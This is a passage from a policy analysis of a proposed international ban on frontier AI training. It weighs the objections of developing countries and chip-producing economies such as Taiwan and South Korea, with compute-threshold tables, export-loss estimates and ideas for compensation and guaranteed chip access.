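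No government appears to have made this argument against a ban. Nigeria and Bangladesh came closest, in speeches to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026 that discussed AI in general. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Kashim Shettima, speaking for Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, refused to yield to "paranoia". He accepted that people could use AI "to wage war" but said that it could also transform public services and productivity, they report. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, feared that the digital divide would become an "artificial intelligence divide" and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies.

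Bangladesh's request is compatible with a ban. Rich countries could transfer existing models, chips and skills to Bangladesh while everyone stopped building more powerful systems, and they might be more generous if they needed its signature. Nigeria's complaint is harder to meet because it concerns how seriously governments should take the danger. A government that regards the warnings as paranoia will see even a small sacrifice as pointless.

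### How much growth AI might bring

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI would raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% in total over ten years if present conditions continued. GDP would rise by more, 0.4%, because firms would also invest in equipment to use with AI. With much wider adoption, productivity would rise by 2.1% and GDP by 4.0%, adding a little under half a percentage point to annual GDP growth.

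The calculation multiplies three quantities for each sector: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers that adopt it, and the saving on each task. If AI could affect 20% of tasks, 10% of firms adopted it and they saved 10% on each of those tasks, productivity would rise by 0.2%. Africa's result is low because about four-fifths of its jobs, many of them in farming, have little exposure to current AI, and fewer than one in ten people use it.

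Better conditions account for most of the difference between the two scenarios. Faster adoption adds 0.8 percentage points, the use of AI in farming another 0.8, and its spread to other sectors 0.3. Schindler and colleagues note that total gains depend less on frontier capabilities than on the three quantities they multiply. If a ban froze AI at its present level and this cost Africa the whole 0.3 points from the spread to new sectors, Africa could still gain 1.8 of the 2.1 points, or about 86%. The loss could be larger, because better models might also attract more users and save more time on each task. Recent studies have found time savings of almost 60% for programmers, about twice the figure economists commonly assume.

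The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, is more enthusiastic, saying that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank reasons that these countries lack doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials, and that training enough of them takes generations, whereas AI can spread expert knowledge quickly. The claim is about expertise and is not a forecast that incomes will grow ten times faster. It also depends on governments providing electricity, internet access, skills and working institutions. The Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth "is hard to find".

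One set of employment estimates gives poor countries a reason to want AI more than rich countries do. AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% expected in rich countries, while putting only 4.5% at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. But Schindler and colleagues put 13% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa at significant risk of replacement, so the number of jobs AI threatens in poor countries still seems uncertain.

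Both institutions undermine the claim that development requires the most powerful systems. The World Bank judges that building frontier models is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. He was advising governments on how to spend their money, not commenting on a ban. A country can also benefit from a large model built elsewhere, so his advice does not prove that poor countries would lose nothing if everyone stopped building them.

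The more immediate obstacles are physical. About half of Sub-Saharan Africa's population has no reliable power, and 78% of firms there report regular outages, which cost them 8.4% of their sales on average. Schindler and colleagues think data centres, as large and dependable customers, could help pay for power stations and grids. A ban would not directly worsen the electricity supply, but if it made investors cancel data centres, some towns might wait longer for electricity.

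### Which models a ban would remove

Engineers estimate the compute used to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, then by six. They use six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model's errors.

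By this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 at which supervision begins under MIRI's draft. At the chip speed that the drafters assume, a university could train it in under five days on 16 H100s without telling anyone. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so its developers would need approval and supervision. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the ceiling, so nobody could lawfully train it.

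Several countries and regions have tried to build models for their own languages. Some of their projects exceed these limits and others do not. The table gives estimates based on the published sizes of three models: InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024 for African languages; the larger of two models that the Indian company Sarvam AI presented in February 2026; and Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in September 2025.

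| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 6 × 10^18 | Unrestricted |
| Sarvam 105B | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Sarvam's model has 105 billion parameters but uses only about a tenth of them for each token, which keeps it under the ceiling. InkubaLM could use more than a thousand times as much compute and still need no permission. Small models can also be useful. The National (2026) quotes Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's report, as saying that models trained from scratch on local languages now handle those languages better than some other models.

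All three models already exist, so a country's loss would be the chance to build the next one at the size of Apertus. This loss matters for poor countries too, because the World Bank lists Apertus among the open models that developers there can adapt.

The Bank expects the largest benefits to come from adaptation. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on medical data from rich countries, and further training on local data might have corrected this. MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training would allow a model with 70 billion parameters to train on about 240 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the text used to train InkubaLM. Developers working on languages with little written material would probably run out of text long before they reached the cap.

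Much of the AI in public services is also far too small to be affected by the limits. Governments in poorer countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI, such as systems for forecasting weather or scoring risks, which needs very little compute. In a study cited by Schindler and colleagues, farmers who used a text-message advisory service had 16.6% higher crop yields and 23% higher farm incomes over one season than similar farmers who did not. The service was not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from who chose to sign up.

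Other successes have relied on very large models. In a Nigerian trial, secondary-school pupils who worked for six weeks with a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 gained the equivalent of about two years of schooling. In Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant using its successor, GPT-4o, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over nearly 40,000 patient visits. The Kenyan result is hard to dismiss, but the Nigerian one may partly reflect extra teaching time, since the comparison group had no additional lessons.

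Miotti's 2023 treaty would take such tools away, but MIRI's draft would not. MIRI's draft does not oblige OpenAI to keep selling them or to keep the price down, so an African health ministry that signed it would want a guarantee of access for as long as the ban lasted.

African countries could not expect an exemption for having too little hardware to be dangerous. Cassava Technologies and Nvidia plan to install 12,000 AI processors in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. If these ran at the speed of H100s and worked together, they could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 hours. The processors could still run existing models for African customers, but only under inspection.

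### The value of models that nobody has built

The objection is stronger for future models than for present ones. Schindler and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as a reason to expect African developers' costs to fall. Scher and colleagues say it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well above the ceiling they propose. A freeze would leave Africans with that model but stop anyone from training a better one of the same size to give away.

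Even without a ban, poor countries might eventually stop receiving new open models for free. The World Bank warns that the share of notable new models released openly has been falling since 2020. If that continued, poor countries would have to buy access to the best systems from a few American and Chinese companies, at whatever price those companies set. A ban would at least stop the gap between open models and the best private ones from widening further.

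The largest benefit a ban might prevent is faster growth for the whole world. The World Bank (2026) expected in June that global productivity would grow by about 0.8% a year in this decade, down from 1.4% in the 2000s, unless there was a major technological shift. AI might provide that shift. Estimates of what it could add to American productivity over ten years range from under 1% to 6%. If a future system raised a poor country's growth by one percentage point a year for twenty years, its people would end up about 22% richer than they would have been otherwise. A ban that lasted decades would deprive them of that gain, and a family near subsistence would feel the loss far more than a family in a rich country.

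An AI system powerful enough to transform Nigeria's economy within a decade would also be closer to what the treaty's drafters fear. Someone who expects such a system can hardly call it science fiction that the system might become hard to control. Extinction would end development everywhere, including in Nigeria. But a government may consider the benefits of powerful AI likely and a catastrophe very unlikely, and the possible growth would then still be a good reason to refuse a ban.

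Poor countries might also reasonably accept more risk than rich ones. About one Nigerian child in ten dies before age five, and a parent there has more to gain from rapid medical progress than a parent in Norway, where such deaths are rare. This part of the objection is perhaps the hardest to answer, because it does not rest on a mistake about the danger. The best reply is that many of those children die of malaria, pneumonia or diarrhoea, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Money, clinics and existing AI tools would save many of them sooner than a superintelligence that does not yet exist.

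Opinion polls find more enthusiasm for AI in many poorer countries. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, in Indonesia 80% and in Thailand 77%, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

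These results warrant some caution. Ipsos interviews people online, so its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the population. Many people there also know little about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in the United States, Germany and Japan said they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The divide also only partly follows income, since the World Bank lists Latin America with the United States and Europe as places where many citizens worry about AI.

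More importantly, the questions were about AI in general. A farmer in Indonesia may like an app that identifies crop diseases and still want governments to forbid superintelligence, just as most Americans want some restraint without wanting to stop AI altogether. It would be much more informative to poll people after describing a ban and what poor countries would receive for joining it.

### What poor countries could receive in return

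Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all must act but rich states must do more. The Straits Times reports that António Guterres has compared AI to climate change and called for developing countries to have an equal voice in both debates. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) goes further, asking states to apply the climate principle to AI cooperation and to invest in publicly owned computing power for the world. The statement addresses AI governance in general and does not ask for a ban.

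The approach used in climate treaties would need changes before it could work for an AI ceiling. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits only for industrial countries, and the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty on such terms. China, which had no limit, became the largest emitter within about ten years. A poor country that emits carbon adds a little to climate change, but one that builds a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by itself. Every country would therefore need the same ceiling. Rich countries could still carry more of the burden by paying for inspections, guaranteeing access to existing models and giving poorer countries more time for paperwork and minor obligations.

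The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. It gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet its early limits. Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs, the main such chemicals, for most uses in 1996, and developing countries followed in 2010. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after that. Donors have since contributed about $5 billion, including a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Rich and developing countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that spends the money.

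The Montreal fund's method would be harder to apply to AI. An accountant can work out what it costs a refrigerator factory to change chemicals because the substitute has a price, but nobody knows the price of a model that was never trained. The IMF estimates allow a rough guess. If a freeze deprived Sub-Saharan Africa of the 0.3 points of productivity that come from spreading AI to new sectors, the region's GDP would be about 0.6% lower after ten years. On an economy of roughly $2 trillion, that is over $11 billion a year for one region, some 35 times the fund's annual budget. It is still small beside the roughly $700 billion that Schindler and colleagues expect five American technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. A ban would make much of that spending unnecessary, but governments would have to find a way to tax it before it disappeared.

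The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows the risk of promising to share technology without committing specific sums. Article IV, which contains the right to peaceful nuclear energy, also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with special regard for developing countries. Many of those countries have complained for decades that exporters withhold technology from them. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation relies on voluntary contributions and has a worldwide target of a little under €100 million a year. In 2008 the main exporting countries made an exception that let India buy nuclear technology although it had never signed the treaty, which gave members that had forgone nuclear weapons reason to question what they had gained in return.

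Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also led to a dispute over what it protected. Iran cited it to defend its uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by defining the protected right precisely, for instance as a right to use existing models and to train new ones below the ceiling. Even then, negotiators would have to decide whether inspectors could refuse a training run that stayed within the limits.

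Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI are mostly modest or vague so far. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as chips, access to AI systems, and the money that AI earns. A ban would make chips harder to share, since each machine would need monitoring, but access to existing models would cost their owners little beyond electricity and hardware. In February 2026, Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion to build basic AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a capacity-building fund at the General Assembly, where South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss the technology's basic benefits. These proposals do not depend on a ban, so a poor country could hope to benefit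 from them without signing one.

MIRI's drafters suggest that the coalition could attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions where stronger incentives were needed. They don't specify how much of either benefit members would receive, or when. Sanctioning a poor country for refusing to join would also directly damage its development, which would strengthen an otherwise debatable objection to the treaty.

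A government that remembers Article IV would want a way to enforce the promise. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country can notify the other members that it cannot meet its obligations because money or technology has not arrived. The members must then discuss the matter, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. An AI treaty could not let a member exceed the ceiling while it waited for a payment, but it could penalize the donors, for example by suspending the vote of any Council member that fell behind on its contributions. The United States and China would resist such a clause, but without one, poor countries would be giving up future models in exchange for a promise they had little means to enforce.

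## Economies that depend on the chip supply chain

A prohibition treaty would threaten income that Taiwan and South Korea already earn from making the chips AI companies buy, whereas poor countries would mostly give up income that AI might bring them later. India, Brazil and many other countries cannot make advanced chips, and a treaty would threaten their access to the ones they buy. It would also threaten hopes of better-paid work in countries that supply the industry with minerals, land or electricity, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which sells cobalt, and Malaysia, which hosts data centres. These countries would need different concessions, because compensating Taiwan for lost chip sales would not address India's need for a guaranteed supply.

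### From lithography to data centres

Making an advanced chip begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine costs roughly $200 million or more and contains mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

The next stage, fabrication, happens mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses ASML's machines to make chips that other companies design. A headline in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) gives TSMC's market share as a record 72.5%. TSMC has factories in Arizona and Japan, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan.

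An AI processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. Memory makers prevent this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Japan supplies chemicals and chipmaking equipment to the whole chip industry. Japan's exports reached a record 11.8 trillion yen in October 2026, and its policymakers worry about a slowdown in AI investment, according to The Business Times' *Japan's exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (2026).

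The United States leads in chip design, mainly through Nvidia, and has more AI data centres than any other country. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn assemble many of the servers those data centres use.

This concentration would help a treaty's inspectors track new chips. But each of these stages is also a choke point, meaning that the few firms or states that control it can cut others off. A ban would need the cooperation of the governments that host these stages, and several of those governments would lose a lot of money by cooperating.

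### What the producers earn

South Korea exported $121.6 billion of goods in November 2026, including $62.98 billion of semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) calculates that chips rose from about 28% of exports to 52% in a year, and that the country now earns more from chips than it did from all its exports in November 2025. The official figures do not show how much of the increase came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or from higher prices rather than larger volumes.

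The boom has raised expectations for the whole economy, and the Bank of Korea increased its 2027 growth forecast from 2.9% to 4.1%. The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026) quotes the economist Park Sang-hyun, who thinks chip exports are safe unless AI investment and data-centre construction slow sharply or conflict between the United States and China gets much worse. A ban would almost certainly cause the slowdown he describes.

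Taiwan depends on the industry even more. It exported $96.76 billion of goods in October, and 83% of that came from two categories, electronic components and information and communication products, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) reports that integrated circuits alone accounted for $31.17 billion. The government expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, its fastest rate in almost half a century, according to The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate* (2026).

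Export figures overstate what a country earns, because the price of a server includes the cost of imported parts. Taiwan's imports rose 75.1% in the year to October, faster than its exports. The two export categories also include phones, laptops and other products that a ban would not affect.

ASML is much less important to the Dutch economy than chips are to Taiwan's or South Korea's. The company sold about €33 billion of equipment and services in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026. Those sales are equal to around 3% of Dutch GDP, and much of the revenue goes to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss.

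Taiwanese officials disagree about how much American AI regulation could hurt Taiwan's economy. The statistics office lists stricter US rules among the risks to growth in 2027 (Wagner, *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*, 2026). The economics ministry expects little effect on orders, and one of its officials said that Washington would not ban data centres it had already approved (World Journal, *台外銷訂單連21紅 創雙新高*, 2026). Neither agency was discussing a ban on advanced AI development.

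### The fall in chip shares

Stock market moves suggested who might lose from an AI slowdown. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for one, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.36% and ASML's by 7.25%, according to 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* reports that Samsung lost 3.8% and SK Hynix more than 5% in Seoul.

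Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of chips, each rose by between 1% and 2% that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that these companies could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had. The United States has both buyers and sellers of chips, so gains among the buyers would offset part of Nvidia's loss, whereas Taiwan and South Korea have mostly sellers.

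This is weak evidence of what a ban would cost. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year American government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Amodei also had not asked anyone to stop training models. Even if his essay caused all of Nvidia's fall, the price alone cannot show whether investors thought the chance of the company losing half its value had risen by about seven percentage points or thought it would certainly lose 3%.

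The fall was also small for these shares. Nvidia gained 8.74% on 27 August after forecasting strong sales, adding two and a half times as much value as it lost on 14 September. Between 29 October and late November, an index of American-listed chip companies fell by about 24%, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*, during a leadership crisis at Nvidia and amid worries about borrowing costs and tariffs.

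Some investors did not expect a slowdown to reduce chip sales. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reports that Billy Leung, an investment strategist, argued that a slowdown would leave spending on chips and power unchanged and give companies longer to earn money from what they had built. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to catch up. A global ban would rule that out, because no developer could lawfully take over the training those two had stopped.

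### How much income a ban would remove

A ban on MIRI's terms would leave part of the chip market intact, because companies could keep running existing models (inference). Taiwan's statistics office attributes much of the demand for computing power to inference and to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026).

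The loss therefore depends on how many chips companies use for training and experiments. Scher and colleagues do not give a figure in their outline of the agreement. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget for 2024 on research and training. Nvidia said early that year that about 40% of its recent data-centre sales had been for inference. Both figures are old, and people use AI much more now, so the industry-wide share of chips used for training and experiments may be lower.

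Suppose that companies own 100 chips, retire a fifth of them each year, and need 50% more chips each year. Without a ban, they would need 150 chips after a year and have 80 left, so they would buy 70. Now suppose that 30 of the original 100 chips were used for training, and a ban stops all training. The other 70 were used for inference, which would need 105 chips after a year. Training chips can also be used for inference, so the companies would still have 80 usable chips and would buy only 25. Sales would be 64% lower than without the ban in the first year, and 30% lower in later years, once the spare chips were in use.

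The table repeats this calculation for two larger training shares. The last two columns apply the lasting fall to the latest monthly exports, assuming that AI accounts for 60% of South Korea's chip exports and 60% of Taiwan's exports in the two technology categories. No official figure confirms either 60% share.

| Share of AI chips used for training | Fall in AI chip sales, year 1 | Year 2 | Later years | Lasting loss of Taiwan's exports | Lasting loss of South Korea's exports |
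|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 54% | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 70% | 100% | 97% | 70% | 35% | 22% |

The lasting losses are large, but they follow a large boom. Even with a training share of 70%, Taiwan would export about $63 billion a month, slightly more than the $61 billion it exported in October 2025. South Korea's exports would be more than 50% higher than a year earlier.

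The first year or two would be much worse. If AI chip sales stopped, Taiwan's exports would fall to about $49 billion a month, a fifth below their October 2025 level, while its companies were still paying for the factories they had built for the boom. That would probably cause a severe recession. Luria expects something similar if progress merely slows, because the big buyers would "just digest what they have". Multi-year supply contracts might reduce the damage, but a buyer whose government had banned training would have a good excuse to cancel.

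These estimates could be too low. If nobody could build better models, inference might grow by only 20% a year instead of 50%. With a training share of 30%, chip sales would then be 94% lower in the first year and 68% lower in the second. Memory prices, which scarcity has raised, would also fall, so South Korea would earn less from the chips in phones and laptops too. But companies may get better answers from an old model by running it for longer, which would require more chips.

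ASML would probably lose the largest share of its sales. Its machines last for decades, and chipmakers buy them mainly to expand, so a lasting fall in chip production could leave factories with more machines than they need. The Executive Council's veto over transfers of such machines could reduce ASML's sales further.

Demand for AI chips may fall sharply even without a ban. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for global spending on AI processors by about 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030, citing weaker demand, tighter financing and regulatory scrutiny, according to International Business Times Australia's *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower*. South Korea's industry minister already wants to develop sources of growth beyond chips. A producer should therefore compare a ban with a future in which AI sales might shrink anyway, though a ban would make the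 loss certain and bring it sooner.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan also has a military reason to fear a ban. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. In his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's technology industry protects it, because a war would cut off products the world needs. An attack would hurt China itself and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. By this argument, a treaty that reduced demand for advanced chips would make Taiwan less valuable to its protectors and leave it in greater danger.

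Critics doubt that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion. China's claim to Taiwan is about territory and national identity, and its leaders might accept great economic damage to enforce it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though the invasion put its gas trade with Europe at risk. American export controls already keep many of TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese buyers, so China has less to lose than it once did. In 2021, the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They assumed that the prospect of capturing the factories intact might make an invasion more attractive.

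The United States also wants to depend less on Taiwan. In 2025 its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that each country make half of the advanced chips that Americans use, and Taiwan's government refused. If production keeps moving to Arizona, the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry will weaken whether or not there is a ban.

A ban might make Taiwan safer. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, it could try to prevent this by blockading Taiwan or bombing the factories there that make American chips. A treaty that ended the race would remove that motive. Taiwan's factories would also keep much of their value, because phones, cars and existing AI services would still need their chips. The safety argument is persuasive only if AI could provide a decisive advantage, but much of the case for the treaty depends on the same assumption.

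Taiwan's legal status is probably a harder problem. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Beijing would therefore object if Taiwan signed as one, and under MIRI's draft Beijing would hold half the seats on the Council. As a partial precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. But an inspector inside TSMC might learn how to make advanced chips reliably, which is what Chinese chipmakers most want to know, whereas a nuclear inspector checking for missing uranium learns few trade secrets. Taiwan would have good reason to insist on inspectors from countries other than China and to keep them out of the production process.

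### Choke points and coercion

Countries that buy chips worry instead that the concentration of the chip supply chain, which makes a ban enforceable, would also let a few states coerce everyone else. At a meeting of Global South countries on 22 September 2026, the Indian foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that "we must not accept or legitimise choke points". Hindustan Times reports that he was referring to supply chains, finance and connectivity. He was not discussing a ban, but his objection to legitimising choke points would apply to one, because the United States can already refuse to sell chips to India and a treaty would turn that power into a lawful means of enforcement.

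The fear that states will use choke points for other purposes has some basis. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute about wartime forced labour. Japan cited security and denied retaliating. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let about 18 close partners buy AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland. None of the three had broken an agreement. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

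Supporters of a treaty can argue that these cases show what happens without one. The United States did not have to consult the countries whose chip supply it capped, and those countries had nowhere to appeal. A treaty could guarantee chips for permitted uses and require the Council to present evidence before cutting off a member's supply.

However, a treaty would also weaken one of the few protections buyers have now, competition between the great powers. A country that cannot get American chips can try to buy Chinese ones from Huawei. Huawei's chips are less capable, but the option of buying them gives Washington a reason not to refuse. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would withhold chips together, and a country that displeased both would have no other large supplier. The buyers' objection is therefore sound as long as the guarantees are vague.

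Jaishankar also said that the Global South's "right to industrialise must not be denied". MIRI's rule on chipmaking machinery could deny that right in practice. India's first large chip factory, which the Tata group is building in Gujarat, is meant to make older chips for products such as cars. If the Council had to approve its machinery, China or the United States could delay an industry that has little to do with superintelligence. Negotiators could mostly solve this by limiting the rule to equipment for advanced chips, although a country that wanted to make its own AI processors would still need permission.

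Some countries have responded to choke points by joining the states that control them. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain took part in the launch. Members worry mainly about coercion by China, which processes about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and restricted their export in 2025. India joined in February 2026, seven months before Jaishankar's speech. He may sincerely object to choke points and still prefer India to be in the group that controls them.

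Pax Silica includes most of the countries whose factories an AI ban would have to monitor, and officials who already share supply-chain information could help track chips. But its purpose is to help its members build AI, and China is not a member. If Pax Silica enforced a ban, Beijing would have strong grounds to call the ban containment. African mineral producers might also see it as a group of their customers.

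### Minerals and sites

At the General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected AI to Africa's minerals and called for more beneficiation, or processing ore at home before exporting it. Both want a larger share of the money others make from their countries' resources.

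A ban would probably cost them little in mineral sales. The Congo mines over two-thirds of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes into batteries and metal alloys, and AI hardware uses only a small part. For the same reason, neither government could stop a ban by withholding minerals. The Congo has nevertheless shown that a dominant supplier can use its position to raise prices. It suspended cobalt exports in 2025, then replaced the suspension with quotas, and the price more than doubled.

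The stronger complaint is that a ban could limit future development. A country that hopes to refine metals for chip factories, or to make components itself, needs the chip industry to keep expanding. If a ban led companies to build fewer factories, African governments would have fewer chances to bargain for one. In response, a treaty could reserve some inspection, repair and recycling work for mineral producers, although this would employ far fewer people than a growing industry.

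Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the Assembly that developing countries should not just house data centres while others make the decisions about AI. According to IANS, he also objected to developing countries giving up water, energy and land while most of the gains go abroad. A ban would slow the construction that creates these demands, and existing centres could stay open to run existing models. But Malaysia would lose investment, and some towns might have paid for power lines to sites that were never finished. Foreign inspectors would also enter its data centres under rules that two other governments could change, which would give Hasan more reason to complain that others make the decisions.

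### Compensation, timing and guaranteed access

With a training share of 30%, the lasting losses in the table come to about $310 billion a year in exports for Taiwan and South Korea together. If half of that were income after imported parts and materials, full compensation would cost about $155 billion a year, far more than any existing environmental or development fund pays. Chip buyers would save the money that producers lost, so governments could in principle tax those savings to fund the compensation, but they would find it hard to keep doing so for decades. Oil exporters have asked for help with lost sales since the 1990s in climate negotiations, and have received little beyond further talks.

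Temporary help is more realistic because the worst losses come first. Sales slump in the first year because companies reuse their training chips for inference. In the earlier example, if the treaty required companies to scrap those chips, they would have to buy 49 new chips instead of 25, and sales would fall by 30% instead of 64%. Scrapping would also leave fewer chips for anyone who wanted to break the ban. It would waste working equipment, and the owners would demand payment, but it would help the producers without a permanent fund.

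The producers are well placed to demand such terms. Scher and colleagues leave Council seats open to states with leverage over AI development, and these could go to the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These countries could demand a seat, or temporary payments, in return for letting inspectors into their factories. India and Malaysia could not bargain in this way.

Producers also have reason to care whether everyone stops together. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. They argue that the ban would weaken the United States, while companies could still improve their algorithms, use existing data centres, or build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They recommend agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined.

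Their argument is useful to chip producers. An American data-centre ban could cut Taiwan's sales to its largest customer without ending the danger, whereas an agreement with a threshold would not require the Netherlands to stop selling machines while a rival carried on. The question is practical, because AI shares fell in November 2026 after the Democrats won the midterm elections, including in states opposed to new data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026).

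A threshold helps buyers less, because the first members would settle the terms among themselves and later ones would have to accept them or face penalties. Leahy and Alfour suggest penalties for much more than developing superintelligence, including export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that "automate too much of their economy". To a government that hopes to grow by automating its factories, this would be a very clear example of what Jaishankar fears. Negotiators would need to limit penalties to training above the ceiling and other steps towards superintelligence, and not penalise ordinary economic success.

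An American company can cut off a foreign customer's online access to a model within minutes, but chips in the customer's own country keep working for several years after deliveries stop. A buyer that feared coercion would therefore prefer chips on its own soil, with a reserved share of each year's production and a rule that only a majority of members could suspend deliveries.

Even chips kept within a country's borders might not be secure. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could distinguish inference from training and so reduce the need for inspections. Buyers will suspect that whoever controls such a mechanism could also switch the chip off. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. Engineers could design a mechanism that only reports how a chip is used, and let every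 treaty member examine the design. If negotiators insisted on an off switch, they could make it work only with the consent of several states from different regions, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could shut down a hospital's computers alone.

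## Libertarian and techno-optimist objections

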